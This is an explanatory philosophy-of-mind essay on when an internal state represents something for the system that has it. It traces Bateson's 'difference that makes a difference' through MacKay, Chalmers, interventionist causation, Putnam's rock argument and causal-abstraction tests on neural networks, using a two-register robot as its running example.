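# When an internal state represents something for the system that has it: the "difference that makes a difference" criterion

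## Internal states, information and causes: the basic ideas

Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists use the word "representation" for an internal state that stands for something else. A pattern of firing in a rat's brain might stand for the rat's position in a maze, and a pattern of activity in a self-driving car's software might stand for a road sign. Researchers posit such states to explain how an animal or a machine acts sensibly on things outside it. Deciding which states qualify is harder, because many states inside a brain, a robot or a language model correlate with something in the world, and some of those have no effect on what the system does. Many philosophers and scientists therefore hold that a state represents something for a system only if the information in the state makes a causal difference to that system. The usual slogan, "a difference that makes a difference", adapts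 a phrase of the anthropologist Gregory Bateson.

Tree rings show why someone might want such a condition. A tree in a seasonal climate grows about one ring a year, so a person who counts the rings in a stump learns roughly how old the tree was when it died. The estimate is rough because a bad enough season may leave no ring, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out. The number of rings carries information about the tree's age, but only onlookers read it. According to the philosopher Manolo Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, the rings "represent nothing to anything in the tree itself". The rings do have effects, since their wood holds the trunk up, but their number has none because no process in the tree uses it to adjust growth or flowering.

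According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007), information of this kind is useful for inference but doesn't explain how the tree works. Similarly, biologists compare mitochondrial DNA across human populations and infer a fairly recent dispersal from Africa. The DNA differences are evidence for the biologists, whether or not the cells use them. Alarm calls are different. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, the entry that replaced the older one, gives the example of a vervet monkey that calls when a snake approaches. Other monkeys hear the call and react, and reacting helps them partly because the call is connected with snakes.

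### The vocabulary

An internal state here means any measurable condition inside a system, such as a firing pattern or the list of activation values in one layer of a neural network. Such a state may or may not represent something. If it does, the physical state or pattern is the vehicle, and what it represents is the content. Only the content can be correct or incorrect. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) gives the example of a thought he has about dinner. Its content is that each person needs 150 grams of pasta, and its vehicle is whatever goes on in his brain when he thinks it.

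Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, uses an adding machine to distinguish the vehicles of representation from their contents. The machine's physical states are paired with numbers. The machine adds if going into the state paired with *n*, and then the state paired with *m*, causes it to go into the state paired with *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles, which do the causing, and the numbers are the contents. Egan also remarks that "mappings are cheap". An observer can pair states with almost anything, so most theorists want a stronger relation before they agree that a state is really about what it is paired with.

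Correlation is the obvious candidate, and mutual information is the standard way to measure it. It gives, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values *x* and *y*. The term p(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together, and p(x) · p(y) is what that probability would be if X and Y were independent. For independent variables, the ratio of p(x, y) to p(x) · p(y) is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Information in a state is decodable when an outside observer can recover it with some readout.

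Artiga explains why mutual information makes a poor definition of representation. It is symmetric, so a tree's age carries exactly as much information about its rings as the rings carry about its age. Representation isn't symmetric, since the monkey's call is about the snake without the snake being about the call. Almost any physical thing also shares mutual information with many others. And mutual information can't be false, because it is only a correlation of a certain strength, and no single reading counts as a mistake.

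Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two variables affects the other, but interventions can. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone, to see what changes. Lighting a fire in a wood produces smoke, but pumping in smoke from a machine doesn't start a fire, even though smoke and fire carry the same amount of information about each other.

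A state misrepresents when its content is false. Thoughts and sentences often misrepresent, but smoke can't in the sense in which it "means" fire, because if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean there was one. Egan quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a system that gets things right has something like meaning only if it can also get them wrong.

### Four aspects and three levels

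Many cases fall between a state that merely correlates with something and a state that steers behaviour, and researchers in different fields apply the word "representation" to different ones. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these cases by four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it.

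When a rat is looking for food in a maze, a state in its brain carries information about a feature of the maze if the two are statistically dependent. The information is useful if it is relevant to the rat's goals. Details about the texture of the walls don't help the rat find its way through, but they would become useful if it started looking for a place to climb out. Usefulness therefore depends on the task, and it is harder to say what is useful to an animal that can change its goals.

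Format concerns how easily a later process could extract the information. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but it is so scattered that no simple readout can recover it until several further stages of processing have rearranged it. Wall texture may be the reverse case, easy to read off but irrelevant to the task. Usability also depends on the system reading the signal. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which holds its original contents only for someone with the key. A person's own visual system has the key to their retina, which an eavesdropper with limited computing power lacks.

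A state can meet all of these conditions, containing exactly what the rat needs in a convenient format, and still have no effect because no later process uses it. The rat uses the state when it causally affects either behaviour straight away or memory and other internal processing that may affect behaviour later.

From the four aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels at which people apply the concept of representation.

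At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. Heart rate represents excitement, and the activity in any layer of a neural network represents the network's input. Machine learning researchers often talk this way, which lets them study the mathematical properties of such states without first settling what a "real" representation is. But Level 1 cannot account for errors. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, but by the Level 1 definition it still represents them, because the statistical dependence between scene and brain state is as strong as it was before the glasses went on.

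Level 2 adds that the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. Researchers typically test this by training a simple decoder on recordings from a brain area or a network layer and measuring how well it recovers some property. In work on neural networks, such a decoder is called a probe. Processing can't add information about the world to a signal, so by the Level 1 measure the visual system can only lose information after the retina. But the processing counts as a gain at Level 2 because it makes hard-to-extract information easy to extract.

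Level 2 also allows for mistakes. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the response correctly represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, if the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. This judgment depends on what the researcher takes the task to be and which decoders they think the system could plausibly contain. Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about either. A state that passes every Level 2 test may also have no effects.

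The "difference that makes a difference" criterion belongs to Level 3, where a state counts as a representation only if the system actually uses it. The natural way to test this is to change the state and see whether behaviour changes as one would expect from its supposed content. Researchers can then explain how the system does perform a task, whereas at Level 2 they can explain only how it might.

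Level 3 has its own drawbacks. Precise interventions on brains are difficult, and experiments that stimulate or silence nerve tissue tend to affect whole regions at once. Finding that a state makes a difference also doesn't settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether its content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have little effect yet. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by sound alone. The stored pattern has almost no effect until the person learns the language, when it begins to have a considerable one.

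Baker and colleagues insist that a Level 3 study is not better than a Level 1 study just for being at Level 3, because the levels serve different research aims. An engineer who wants to reuse part of a trained network for a new task, for example, needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network ever used it. That seems right, but claims at some levels take more work to support than claims at others. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Answers varied widely, but nobody marked a higher level for publishing than for thinking. Responses to one poster are weak evidence, but this pattern is what one would expect if Level 3 claims are harder to support. Results at Levels 1 and 2 do not settle whether a state represents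 something for the system that has it, however good the decoder is.

### A robot with two registers

A very simple machine shows exactly how information that can be read from an internal state differs from information the system uses. A robot has to fetch food that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Its sensor reports the correct side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. Two memory registers, A and B, each copy the sensor's reading. Register A drives the motor, so when A holds "left" the robot goes left. Register B is not connected to the motor or to anything else downstream.

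How much information about the food does each register carry? Food on the left with "left" in the register has a probability of 0.45, and so does the matching case on the right. Each of the two mismatches has a probability of 0.05. Both sides are equally likely and so are both readings, which makes p(x) · p(y) equal to 0.25 in all four cases. The formula then gives

I = 0.9 · log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

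for A, and the same for B. MacKay (2003), in a textbook on information theory, arrives at the same number for a communication channel that flips one bit in ten: 1 bit, minus the roughly 0.47 bits of uncertainty that the noise leaves behind. Half a bit may look stingy for a sensor that is right nine times out of ten. But a blind guess is already right half the time, and someone reading the register has no way to know which readings are the bad ones.

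Suppose an observer only watches the robot. In normal operation, registers A and B always hold the same value, and each perfectly predicts the robot's next move. Register B carries a full bit of information about which way the robot will go, which is more than it carries about the food. Even with a year of recordings, the observer could not tell which register drives the motor.

We can find out which register the robot uses by intervening on each. If we overwrite A with the result of a coin toss before each move, the robot goes left or right at random, and its success rate drops from 90% to 50%. If we do the same to B, the success rate stays at 90%. The robot therefore uses only A, although an observer can read both registers. During the first experiment B still holds the sensor's reading, so an observer could use B to find the food 90% of the time, while the robot finds it only 50% of the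 time.

At Level 1, both registers represent the side the food is on. They also do at Level 2, because the information is relevant to the task and a single bit is about the most usable format possible. At Level 3, only A represents it. B may still be useful, for instance as a spare that an engineer could connect if A failed.

On one trial in ten, A holds the wrong side ("left" while the food is on the right, or the reverse), and the robot goes to the empty side. This may be misrepresentation, but the 0.53 bits of information A carries about the food's location can't establish that, because the figure is an average over all trials and doesn't show whether A is false on any particular one. The correlations also don't establish that A is about the food, since A copies the sensor perfectly and so carries a full bit about the sensor's reading. If the content of A were "the sensor reads left",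 A would never be wrong.

Information counts as used only if its effect fits its content, so causal influence alone is not enough either. If the builder crosses the leads between A and the motor, "left" sends the robot right. A still carries 0.53 bits about the food and still controls every move, but the robot now succeeds 10% of the time, and randomising A would raise that to 50%. Baker and colleagues describe the wearer of prism glasses in similar terms, as someone who gets the information but reaches to the wrong place. Theories of function and error address what it takes for an effect to fit its content.

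## What Bateson meant by a difference which makes a difference

In his lecture *Form, Substance, and Difference*, Bateson (1970) wanted to explain what a mind is, not to define representation. To do this, he needed an account of what passes along nerves and other channels of communication. He had long taken part in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and he thought psychologists had borrowed the wrong model from physics. Forces and impacts explain why a nail goes into a plank, but in his view they don't explain why a person answers a letter.

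The lecture honoured Alfred Korzybski, a writer on language whose best-known remark is that the map is not the territory. Bateson asked what gets from the territory onto the map. If the land were perfectly uniform, a surveyor could draw only its edge, where the uniformity stops. Everything else on a map also marks a difference, such as a change in altitude or vegetation.

A piece of paper in front of Bateson differed from the wood of the lectern in colour and texture, but he could not locate that difference in the paper, in the wood, or in the space between them. He concluded that a difference is abstract. It can still have physical consequences, because paper and wood reflect light differently and an eye responds to the contrast.

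There are also far too many differences for anyone to take in. Bateson borrowed an example from Kant, a piece of chalk about which there are infinitely many potential facts. The chalk differs from the sun and from the moon, and each of its molecules is in one place when it might have been in countless others. The senses of a person looking at the chalk respond to only a few differences, perhaps the white of the chalk against a dark table, and only those become information. A kitchen scale would respond to the chalk's weight and ignore its colour. In this sense, a receiver selects a difference just by being built so that the difference affects it, without any act of choice.

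### Triggering and pushing

People who quote Bateson's definition often leave out its second half, where he explains that a difference can make a difference because the pathways it travels along already have their own energy. When a hammer strikes a nail, the energy of the blow travels down the nail and drives in the point. In a nerve fibre, by contrast, living tissue at each step uses energy from its own metabolism to recreate the signal and pass it on. Bateson therefore disliked the word "impulse" for what travels in a nerve, and preferred "news of a difference". Similarly, in the robot with two registers, register A determines which way the robot goes, while the battery supplies the energy to turn the wheels.

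If the receiver supplies the energy, the trigger can be very weak, or even the absence of something. "The letter which you do not write can get an angry reply," Bateson said. A tax form that nobody fills in can prompt the tax office to act, because the officials get their energy from the food they eat.

Something that doesn't happen can still make a difference. Suppose the tax office expects a form by a certain date. If the form comes, a clerk ticks a name on a list. If it doesn't, the name stays unticked and someone sends a demand. The unticked name is an ordinary physical condition, and what the office does depends on whether the name is ticked. Similarly, an engineer could build register A so that zero volts sends the robot left and five volts sends it right, and zero volts would steer the robot as effectively as five. Bateson wasn't sure that "effects" was still the right word for what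 differences bring about, and philosophers still argue over whether an absence can strictly be a cause. An experimenter who intervenes on the register needs only the weaker claim that the robot's direction depends on which of the two voltages is present.

Bateson allowed exceptions to the energy condition. He noted that each relay in a digital computer has its own energy supply, but energy from behind pushes the signal along the wire between relays. Old analogue devices such as tide-predicting machines still compute, even though the energy supplied at one end commonly drives the whole machine.

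### MacKay's readiness to act

Donald MacKay, a British physicist, was working on a similar idea. He met Bateson at a cybernetics conference in 1951, according to Information Philosopher. Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory three years earlier, was there too. Shannon measured information by the probabilities of signals and deliberately left meaning out. Logan recounts in *What is Information?* that MacKay argued for defining information by what changes in the receiver. Shannon's definition won, largely because engineers could calculate with it and nobody knew how to measure information by MacKay's.

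Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* quotes the main passages of MacKay's account. For MacKay, information is whatever alters an organism's "total adaptive readiness", which is everything it is prepared to do to pursue its goals if circumstances call for it. The meaning of a message to a recipient is the selection the message makes among the recipient's possible states of readiness.

Suppose a cyclist hears on the radio that a bridge is closed. She goes on eating breakfast, but if she sets out for town later, she will take the other road. The same announcement changes almost nothing for a neighbour who never uses the bridge. This is why MacKay treats meaning as a relation between a message and a recipient. His account also improves on a crude reading of Bateson's phrase, because a difference can matter by changing what the system *would* do. An experimenter who tested the cyclist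 only at breakfast would wrongly conclude that the news had no effect on her.

Adams objects that MacKay never explains what makes a state about one thing in particular, in the sense of "about" that allows a state to be false. MacKay did say that information about X determines the form of one's readiness for X. But a cyclist who avoids the bridge is equally ready for a closed bridge, a flood or a police checkpoint. A false announcement would also have changed the cyclist's readiness as the true one did. Adams seems to be right that readiness alone doesn't determine a state's content.

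### Where the wording came from

Logan credits MacKay with a similar phrase, "a distinction that makes a difference", in a 1969 book. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in Edge's *A Difference That Makes a Difference*, credits the phrase to both MacKay and Bateson. Information Philosopher's *Gregory Bateson* suggests that the philosopher Herbert Feigl "may have been the origin" in 1949.

Feigl (1943), in *Logical Empiricism*, came close to Bateson's phrase when he wrote that a difference that is to be a difference must make a difference. He meant this as a crude paraphrase of a maxim that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1878. William James had made nearly the same remark before Feigl, in *Pragmatism*, his lectures from 1906 and 1907. One of his examples was a quarrel between people who agree that something makes dough rise but disagree about whether it is a brownie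 or an elf. The quarrel is empty because no experiment's result would depend on who was right. Bateson's lecture mentions neither Feigl nor the pragmatists, and he may have picked up the wording from any of them or from none.

Feigl was also answering a different question, which was when a sentence has factual meaning. He held that it does only if asserting it and denying it differ in something people could in principle observe. A statement of the exact position of one molecule in Bateson's chalk passes that test, since people can investigate where a molecule is. But the position isn't information for the person looking at the chalk, because it has no effect on that person.

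### The light switch

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Bateson's phrase into something closer to a definition. He began with Shannon's idea that information involves one state out of a set of possible states. These sets are abstract, so Chalmers needed a rule for finding them in physical objects. He took the range of possible effects at the end of a causal pathway leading away from the object, and counted physical states of the object that have the same effect there as one information state.

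Chalmers's example is a light switch whose lever can rest anywhere between up and down. While the lever is less than about a third of the way down, the light is on. Below that point it is off. A lever that is fully up and a lever that is a quarter of the way down are in physically different positions, and a ruler would show it, but the light is on in both cases. They are therefore the same information state. If f(s) stands for the effect that a physical state s has at the end of the pathway, the rule is that

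s₁ and s₂ are the same information state exactly when f(s₁) = f(s₂).

The lever has infinitely many positions, but f has only two values, "on" and "off", so the switch has two information states. With a dimmer, f takes a continuous range of values, so even small turns of the knob now make a difference, though its colour still doesn't. Each tiny location on a compact disc has its own effect on the player, so the disc's information state is a long string of two-way choices. A mark on the back of the disc has no effect on the player, so it doesn't change the information state.

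This makes Bateson's idea of selection more exact and shows that which states count as distinct depends on the pathway. Someone who runs a finger along the lever can feel the difference between "fully up" and "a quarter of the way down", so these are two states on the pathway through the fingertip, though they are one state on the pathway to the light. In the robot, register B has no distinct states on the pathway to the motor, because neither of its values changes what the motor does, but it has two on a pathway to an observer's screen.

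Chalmers left his principle informal and declined to give precise criteria for when a physical system realises a set of information states. He wanted the notion for a speculative theory in which information has both a physical and an experienced side, and he thought it too early to fix the details. He also made clear that his framework has no semantic content. It groups the lever's positions by their effect on the light, but this doesn't make any position *about* the light or the hand that moved the lever.

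### How much the slogan lets in

Bateson's own example of a heat engine shows how permissive the slogan is. A simple heat engine is a cylinder of gas with a piston. The gas expands when the cylinder touches something hot and contracts when it touches something cold, which moves the piston up and down. Each cycle reduces the temperature difference, and the engine stops when none is left. Bateson said that someone studying communication would regard the whole engine as "a sense organ which is triggered by temperature difference" and would call the difference information. The difference also provides the engine's energy, but he considered that only a special case.

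Allowing the special case removes the contrast between the nerve and the nail. In the engine, the temperature difference itself drives the motion. If such a difference counts as information, almost every causal chain qualifies. The difference between a hard blow and a soft one would be information for the nail, since it changes how deep the nail goes, and the slope of a hill would be information for the stream that runs down it.

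A strict energy condition would be both too strong and too weak. It would exclude the nail and the stream, but it would also exclude the tide-predicting machine and let in a row of dominoes. Each domino stands on end with its own stored energy, and the domino before it only tips it over. The fall passes down the row much as a signal passes along a nerve.

A better restriction comes from Bateson's own claim that the simplest unit of mind is a circuit in which messages go round and the system proceeds by trial and error. In his later book *Mind and Nature* (1979), according to Information Philosopher's summary, he required both circular chains of this kind and a separate supply of energy. This restriction excludes dominoes, which form no such circuit, but still admits some very simple machines, such as a steam engine with a governor, because what the governor does now depends partly on what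 it did a moment ago. That may be tolerable, but Bateson also let the boundaries of the system move, which is a more serious difficulty. He counted the man, the stick and the street as parts of one system when explaining how a blind man walks, but left the stick out when explaining how the same man eats his lunch.

This is a sensible way to decide what belongs in an explanation, but it can't show whom the information is for. An extra ring in a tree stump changes the number that a botanist writes down, so it is a difference which makes a difference. To exclude it, one has to say that the system is the tree alone rather than the tree and the botanist together, and the slogan gives no reason to say so.

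Bateson's phrase therefore needs a receiver that counts as a system in its own right. MacKay's receivers had goals, which rules out nails and streams but not homing missiles. In a 1969 book that Adams discusses, Dennett reserved the term "intelligent storage" for information that is "for the system itself", and his test was whether the resulting behaviour suits the system's needs. *Bateson information revisited* (Cárdenas-García and Ireland, 2020) goes further and traces all information to the way living beings produce themselves. This gives the phrase a definite receiver, but it comes close to deciding by definition whether a robot could be one.

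Even with the receiver fixed, the slogan doesn't determine what a signal represents. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, points out that a signal's content depends on its link to something else and is not a property of the signal itself. Bateson's lecture allows too many such links. In a footnote he says that at every step along a pathway, the state before the step is a territory and the state after it is a map. A state deep in the brain would then be a map of the nerve activity just before it. If that activity in turn maps the retina, and the retina maps the light, the slogan doesn't explain why the brain state should be about the lectern rather than one of these earlier steps. The same problem arose with the robot's register A, which could be about the sensor or the food.

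There is also no room for error. Chalmers notes that an imperfect pressing of a recording is in a different information state from a good one, because it has different effects in the player. By that rule, the bad disc is a good copy of some other string of bits, and one can call it a faulty copy of the symphony only by bringing in the master recording and what the factory was supposed to produce. The rule can't pick out the robot's mistakes either, because when register A holds "left" and the food is on the right, A has the same effect on the motor that "left" always has.

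Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao found a related gap in mathematical models in which one agent sends a signal and another acts on it. When false signals matter, many theorists tacitly rely on a richer notion of content than information theory provides, though they think information theory is enough for these models. Shea and colleagues define this richer "functional content" by the states of the world that help keep senders and receivers using the signal as they do. A signal sent when none of those states holds can then be false, even though it has its usual effect on the receiver.

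## When a physical system has an internal variable with effects

Bateson never defined what it is for one thing to make a difference to another, but the philosopher James Woodward did, in an account of causation called interventionism. It builds on the commonsense idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way should change Y. In Woodward's version, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. The intervention has to be possible in principle, even if nobody could carry it out.

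An intervention changes X "in the right way" only if it cuts X off from its usual causes and affects Y only through X. In the robot with two registers, overwriting A with the result of a coin toss meets both conditions, because A stops copying the sensor and the coin toss can affect the motor only through A. Moving the food is not an intervention on either register, because it changes both of them together through the sensor.

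### Red or scarlet

Before intervening on anything, someone has to choose which variables to consider. The philosopher Stephen Yablo showed why this choice matters with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Swapping the target for a green one would stop her, so its redness was a cause of the peck. But the swap would also remove the scarlet, so by the same test its being scarlet was a cause too.

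Red still seems the better answer, and Woodward's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* explains why in terms of proportionality. A causal claim is proportional to the extent that it represents the full range of ways the effect depends on the cause. The claim about scarlet leaves out that Sophie would also peck at a crimson target. The claim that she pecks because the target is coloured is false, since she ignores green.

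A researcher would do much the same by following Chalmers's rule for the light switch, which merges lever positions that have the same effect. Suppose a rat turns left whenever a certain cell fires more than 20 times a second. If the cell fired 27 times in a second, the researcher would say only that the rat turned left because the cell fired more than 20 times.

Proportionality works only if the right variables are available. If the only targets considered are scarlet and green, a variable with those two values predicts every peck, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer red. If any variable is allowed, "Something makes Sophie peck, or nothing does" covers every case, including a scientist stimulating her brain with an electrode, but explains almost nothing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism goes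 wrong in one of these two ways, recommending explanations that are either too detailed or nearly vacuous.

Proportionality is harder to apply when chance is involved. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward, points out that proportionality counts against merging states if doing so loses information about the effect, and that Woodward says much less about systems that aren't deterministic. If Sophie pecked at scarlet targets 95% of the time and at crimson ones 90% of the time, merging them into "red" would lose a little information. Brains are noisy, and very small differences in firing may shift the probability of some behaviour. A strict rule would therefore push researchers towards the most detailed description available, which they rarely want.

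Once a theorist has chosen a set of variables, experiments can still settle which of them affect which. But the theorist has much more freedom in choosing variables inside a system, because they can be defined almost at will.

### A rock that runs every program

A cognitive scientist might propose that a child who compares two faces has an internal variable with two values, "same" and "different". By a lax standard, this is true of the child's brain if its physical states can be mapped to the states in the theory so that the brain goes through the sequence the theory predicts. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that by this standard every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows each.

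Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument step by step. His example is a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. s₁ is the collection of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second, and so on up to s₇. If "A" is defined as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton of this kind. The philosopher John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

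Chalmers objects that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, while an automaton's rules concern what *would* follow each state, however the system got into it. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a physical state that has no place in the mapping. And if the automaton also has states C and D, which it didn't enter on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. This objection is very close to Woodward's demand, since both concern what would happen if something put the system into a given state. Chalmers doesn't also object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support that objection.

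Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument as far as he can. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through its states reliably whatever happens outside, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position starts a separate sequence of states, and enough of these sequences will cover all the automaton's states and transitions. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

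Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. A machine that keeps a complete record of its inputs is in a different state after every possible history, so we can label each of those states with whatever state the automaton would have reached by then. If we add such a record and a dial to a machine that prints 0 whatever number goes in, then under the definition it implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and prints 0 either way. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive", but he thinks it is unavoidable as long as the automaton's states have no parts.

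His solution is the "combinatorial state automaton", whose state is a list of values and whose rules specify how each item's next value depends on the others. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each item, and the rules have to hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never come up by themselves. Input records fail this test. If each of three regions keeps its own record, region 1's next state depends only on region 1 and the input, whereas the automaton's rules usually make it depend on regions 2 and 3 as well.

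A fake can still meet the definition if every region copies the full contents of all three at every step. The records then triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No realistic system could do this, but Chalmers admits that even an impossible fake shouldn't count, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

Two objections to Chalmers matter less here than they do for theories of consciousness. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that one system might implement several automata at once, and so have several minds. Chalmers accepts this, since a computer can run two programs, and it is compatible with each program's variables really being there. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what a system would have done. This matters more for consciousness, because it seems odd that someone's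 experience could depend on a connection that is doing nothing at the time. It matters less here because asking whether a state makes a difference to behaviour means asking what would happen if the state were different.

The requirement for separate regions is a more practical problem. Chalmers notes that computers with virtual memory fail to meet it, because they store the same variable in different places at different times. But without any such requirement, an arbitrary mapping from the state of the whole system could supply each item on the list, and the trivial cases would return. This dilemma is especially acute for trained neural networks, because they usually spread each piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces.

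### Matching a circuit to a network

Neural networks are convenient for studying this question. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in a sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about them, because anyone with access can read off every weight and activation. We still lack a simpler description that people can follow, and a way to tell whether it is true of the network.

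In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose such a test. They start from causal models, which consist of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of certain others. Their example is a small circuit for a task that psychologists have given to animals and children. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, say a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the relation in one pair is the same as in the other. The right answer is "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not learned it.

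The circuit has four inputs with values 0 or 1. A₁ and A₂ stand for the shapes, A₃ and A₄ for the faces. The rest works as follows:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input while setting an internal variable to the value it would have on another input. Suppose the first input is two squares and two smiling faces. Both pairs match, so B₁ and B₂ are 1 and the answer is "yes". In a second input, one face smiles and the other frowns, so B₂ is 0. When this value is copied into the first run, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer changes to "no". B₂ now has the value for "different" although both faces in the first input are smiling, and Geiger and colleagues count this as B₂ misrepresenting the faces.

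Geiger and colleagues first build a network by hand that contains this circuit. In its first hidden layer, two neurons compare the shapes: one holds A₁ − A₂ and the other A₂ − A₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Both neurons are at 0 if the shapes match, while one is at 1 and the other at 0 if they differ. B₁ therefore corresponds to this pair of neurons, with value 1 when the two are equal. Another pair does the same for the faces and corresponds to B₂. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

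The interchange intervention has a counterpart in the network. If we run the network on two squares and two smiling faces, but copy in the values that the second pair of neurons has when one face smiles and the other frowns, the output changes from "yes" to "no", just as the circuit's does. It doesn't matter which of the two neurons is at 1, so the circuit merges these two states, in line with proportionality.

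The general condition is that this has to work for every intervention in a specified set. Write L for the detailed system and H for the simple model. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then for every intervention *i* in the set,

τ( result of running L under *i* ) = result of running H under ω(*i*).

Suppose we intervene on the network and translate the result into the circuit's terms. The outcome must be the same as if we had translated the intervention first and carried it out on the circuit. The rock fails this condition for the reason Chalmers gave. Putting it into a state it would have had at another time doesn't make it continue as the automaton would.

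### Rotating the activations

Geiger and another team had already looked for the same circuit in a network that learned the task from examples. They did not find it in any group of neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer.

Two neurons' activations on a given input define a point on a graph, with one neuron's value along each axis. A rotation describes the same point using a new pair of axes at an angle to the old ones. Each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of the two activations, and no information is lost because the conversion is reversible. To do an interchange intervention in the rotated space, the experimenter converts the activations to the new coordinates, replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, converts back to neuron activations and lets the network continue.

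Geiger and colleagues call such a change of variables a translation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm meets the matching condition for *some* translation of the network. This replaces Chalmers's separate regions with separate coordinates. It is hard to see how else one could credit a trained network with variables like B₁, but allowing translations also counts some dubious cases as implementations.

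The robot with two registers provides one. Suppose −1 stands for "left" and +1 for "right", and we describe the registers by their average and their difference instead of by A and B. Apart from a change of scale, this is a rotation. In normal operation, A and B agree, so the difference is always 0. Now suppose both registers hold "left" in one run, and we replace their average with its value from a run in which both hold "right". Converting back to A and B puts "right" in both registers, and the robot goes right. The average passes every interchange test, even though half of it lies in register B, which is connected to nothing. The problem is worse if the two coordinates are B itself and the difference between A and B. Setting B while holding the difference at 0 also changes A, so the idle register appears to steer the robot perfectly.

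Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with the same structure. Its internal variable D₁ registers whether the shapes match, while a second variable, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. No later variable depends on D₁, so, like register B, it has no effect. But comparing D₁ with D₂ shows whether the faces match, so a translation exists that turns this circuit into the original one, in which B₁ and B₂ both affect the output. Under this translation, "setting B₁ to 1" means fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewriting the rule for D₂ so that it checks only whether the faces match. The output changes as it should, but only because of the new rule for D₂.

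Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this as a real implementation if the aim is to explain a single, precisely specified behaviour, because an experimenter can use the translation to control the output. They acknowledge that many people will feel otherwise, and those people seem to be right if the question is whether the system uses D₁. Changing D₁ alone has no effect, and an experimenter who has to rebuild D₂ to get an effect has learned about D₂, not D₁.

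### Any algorithm in almost any network

How bad can this get? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any one-to-one mapping of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task meets the matching condition in any network that performs the task, given some mild assumptions. The interventions in question are the ones experimenters actually use, which copy in values from other runs. The assumptions are:

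1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is endless. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
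5. The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which looks the most demanding, almost surely holds for language models of the usual type when their weights are still random, if one ignores rounding.

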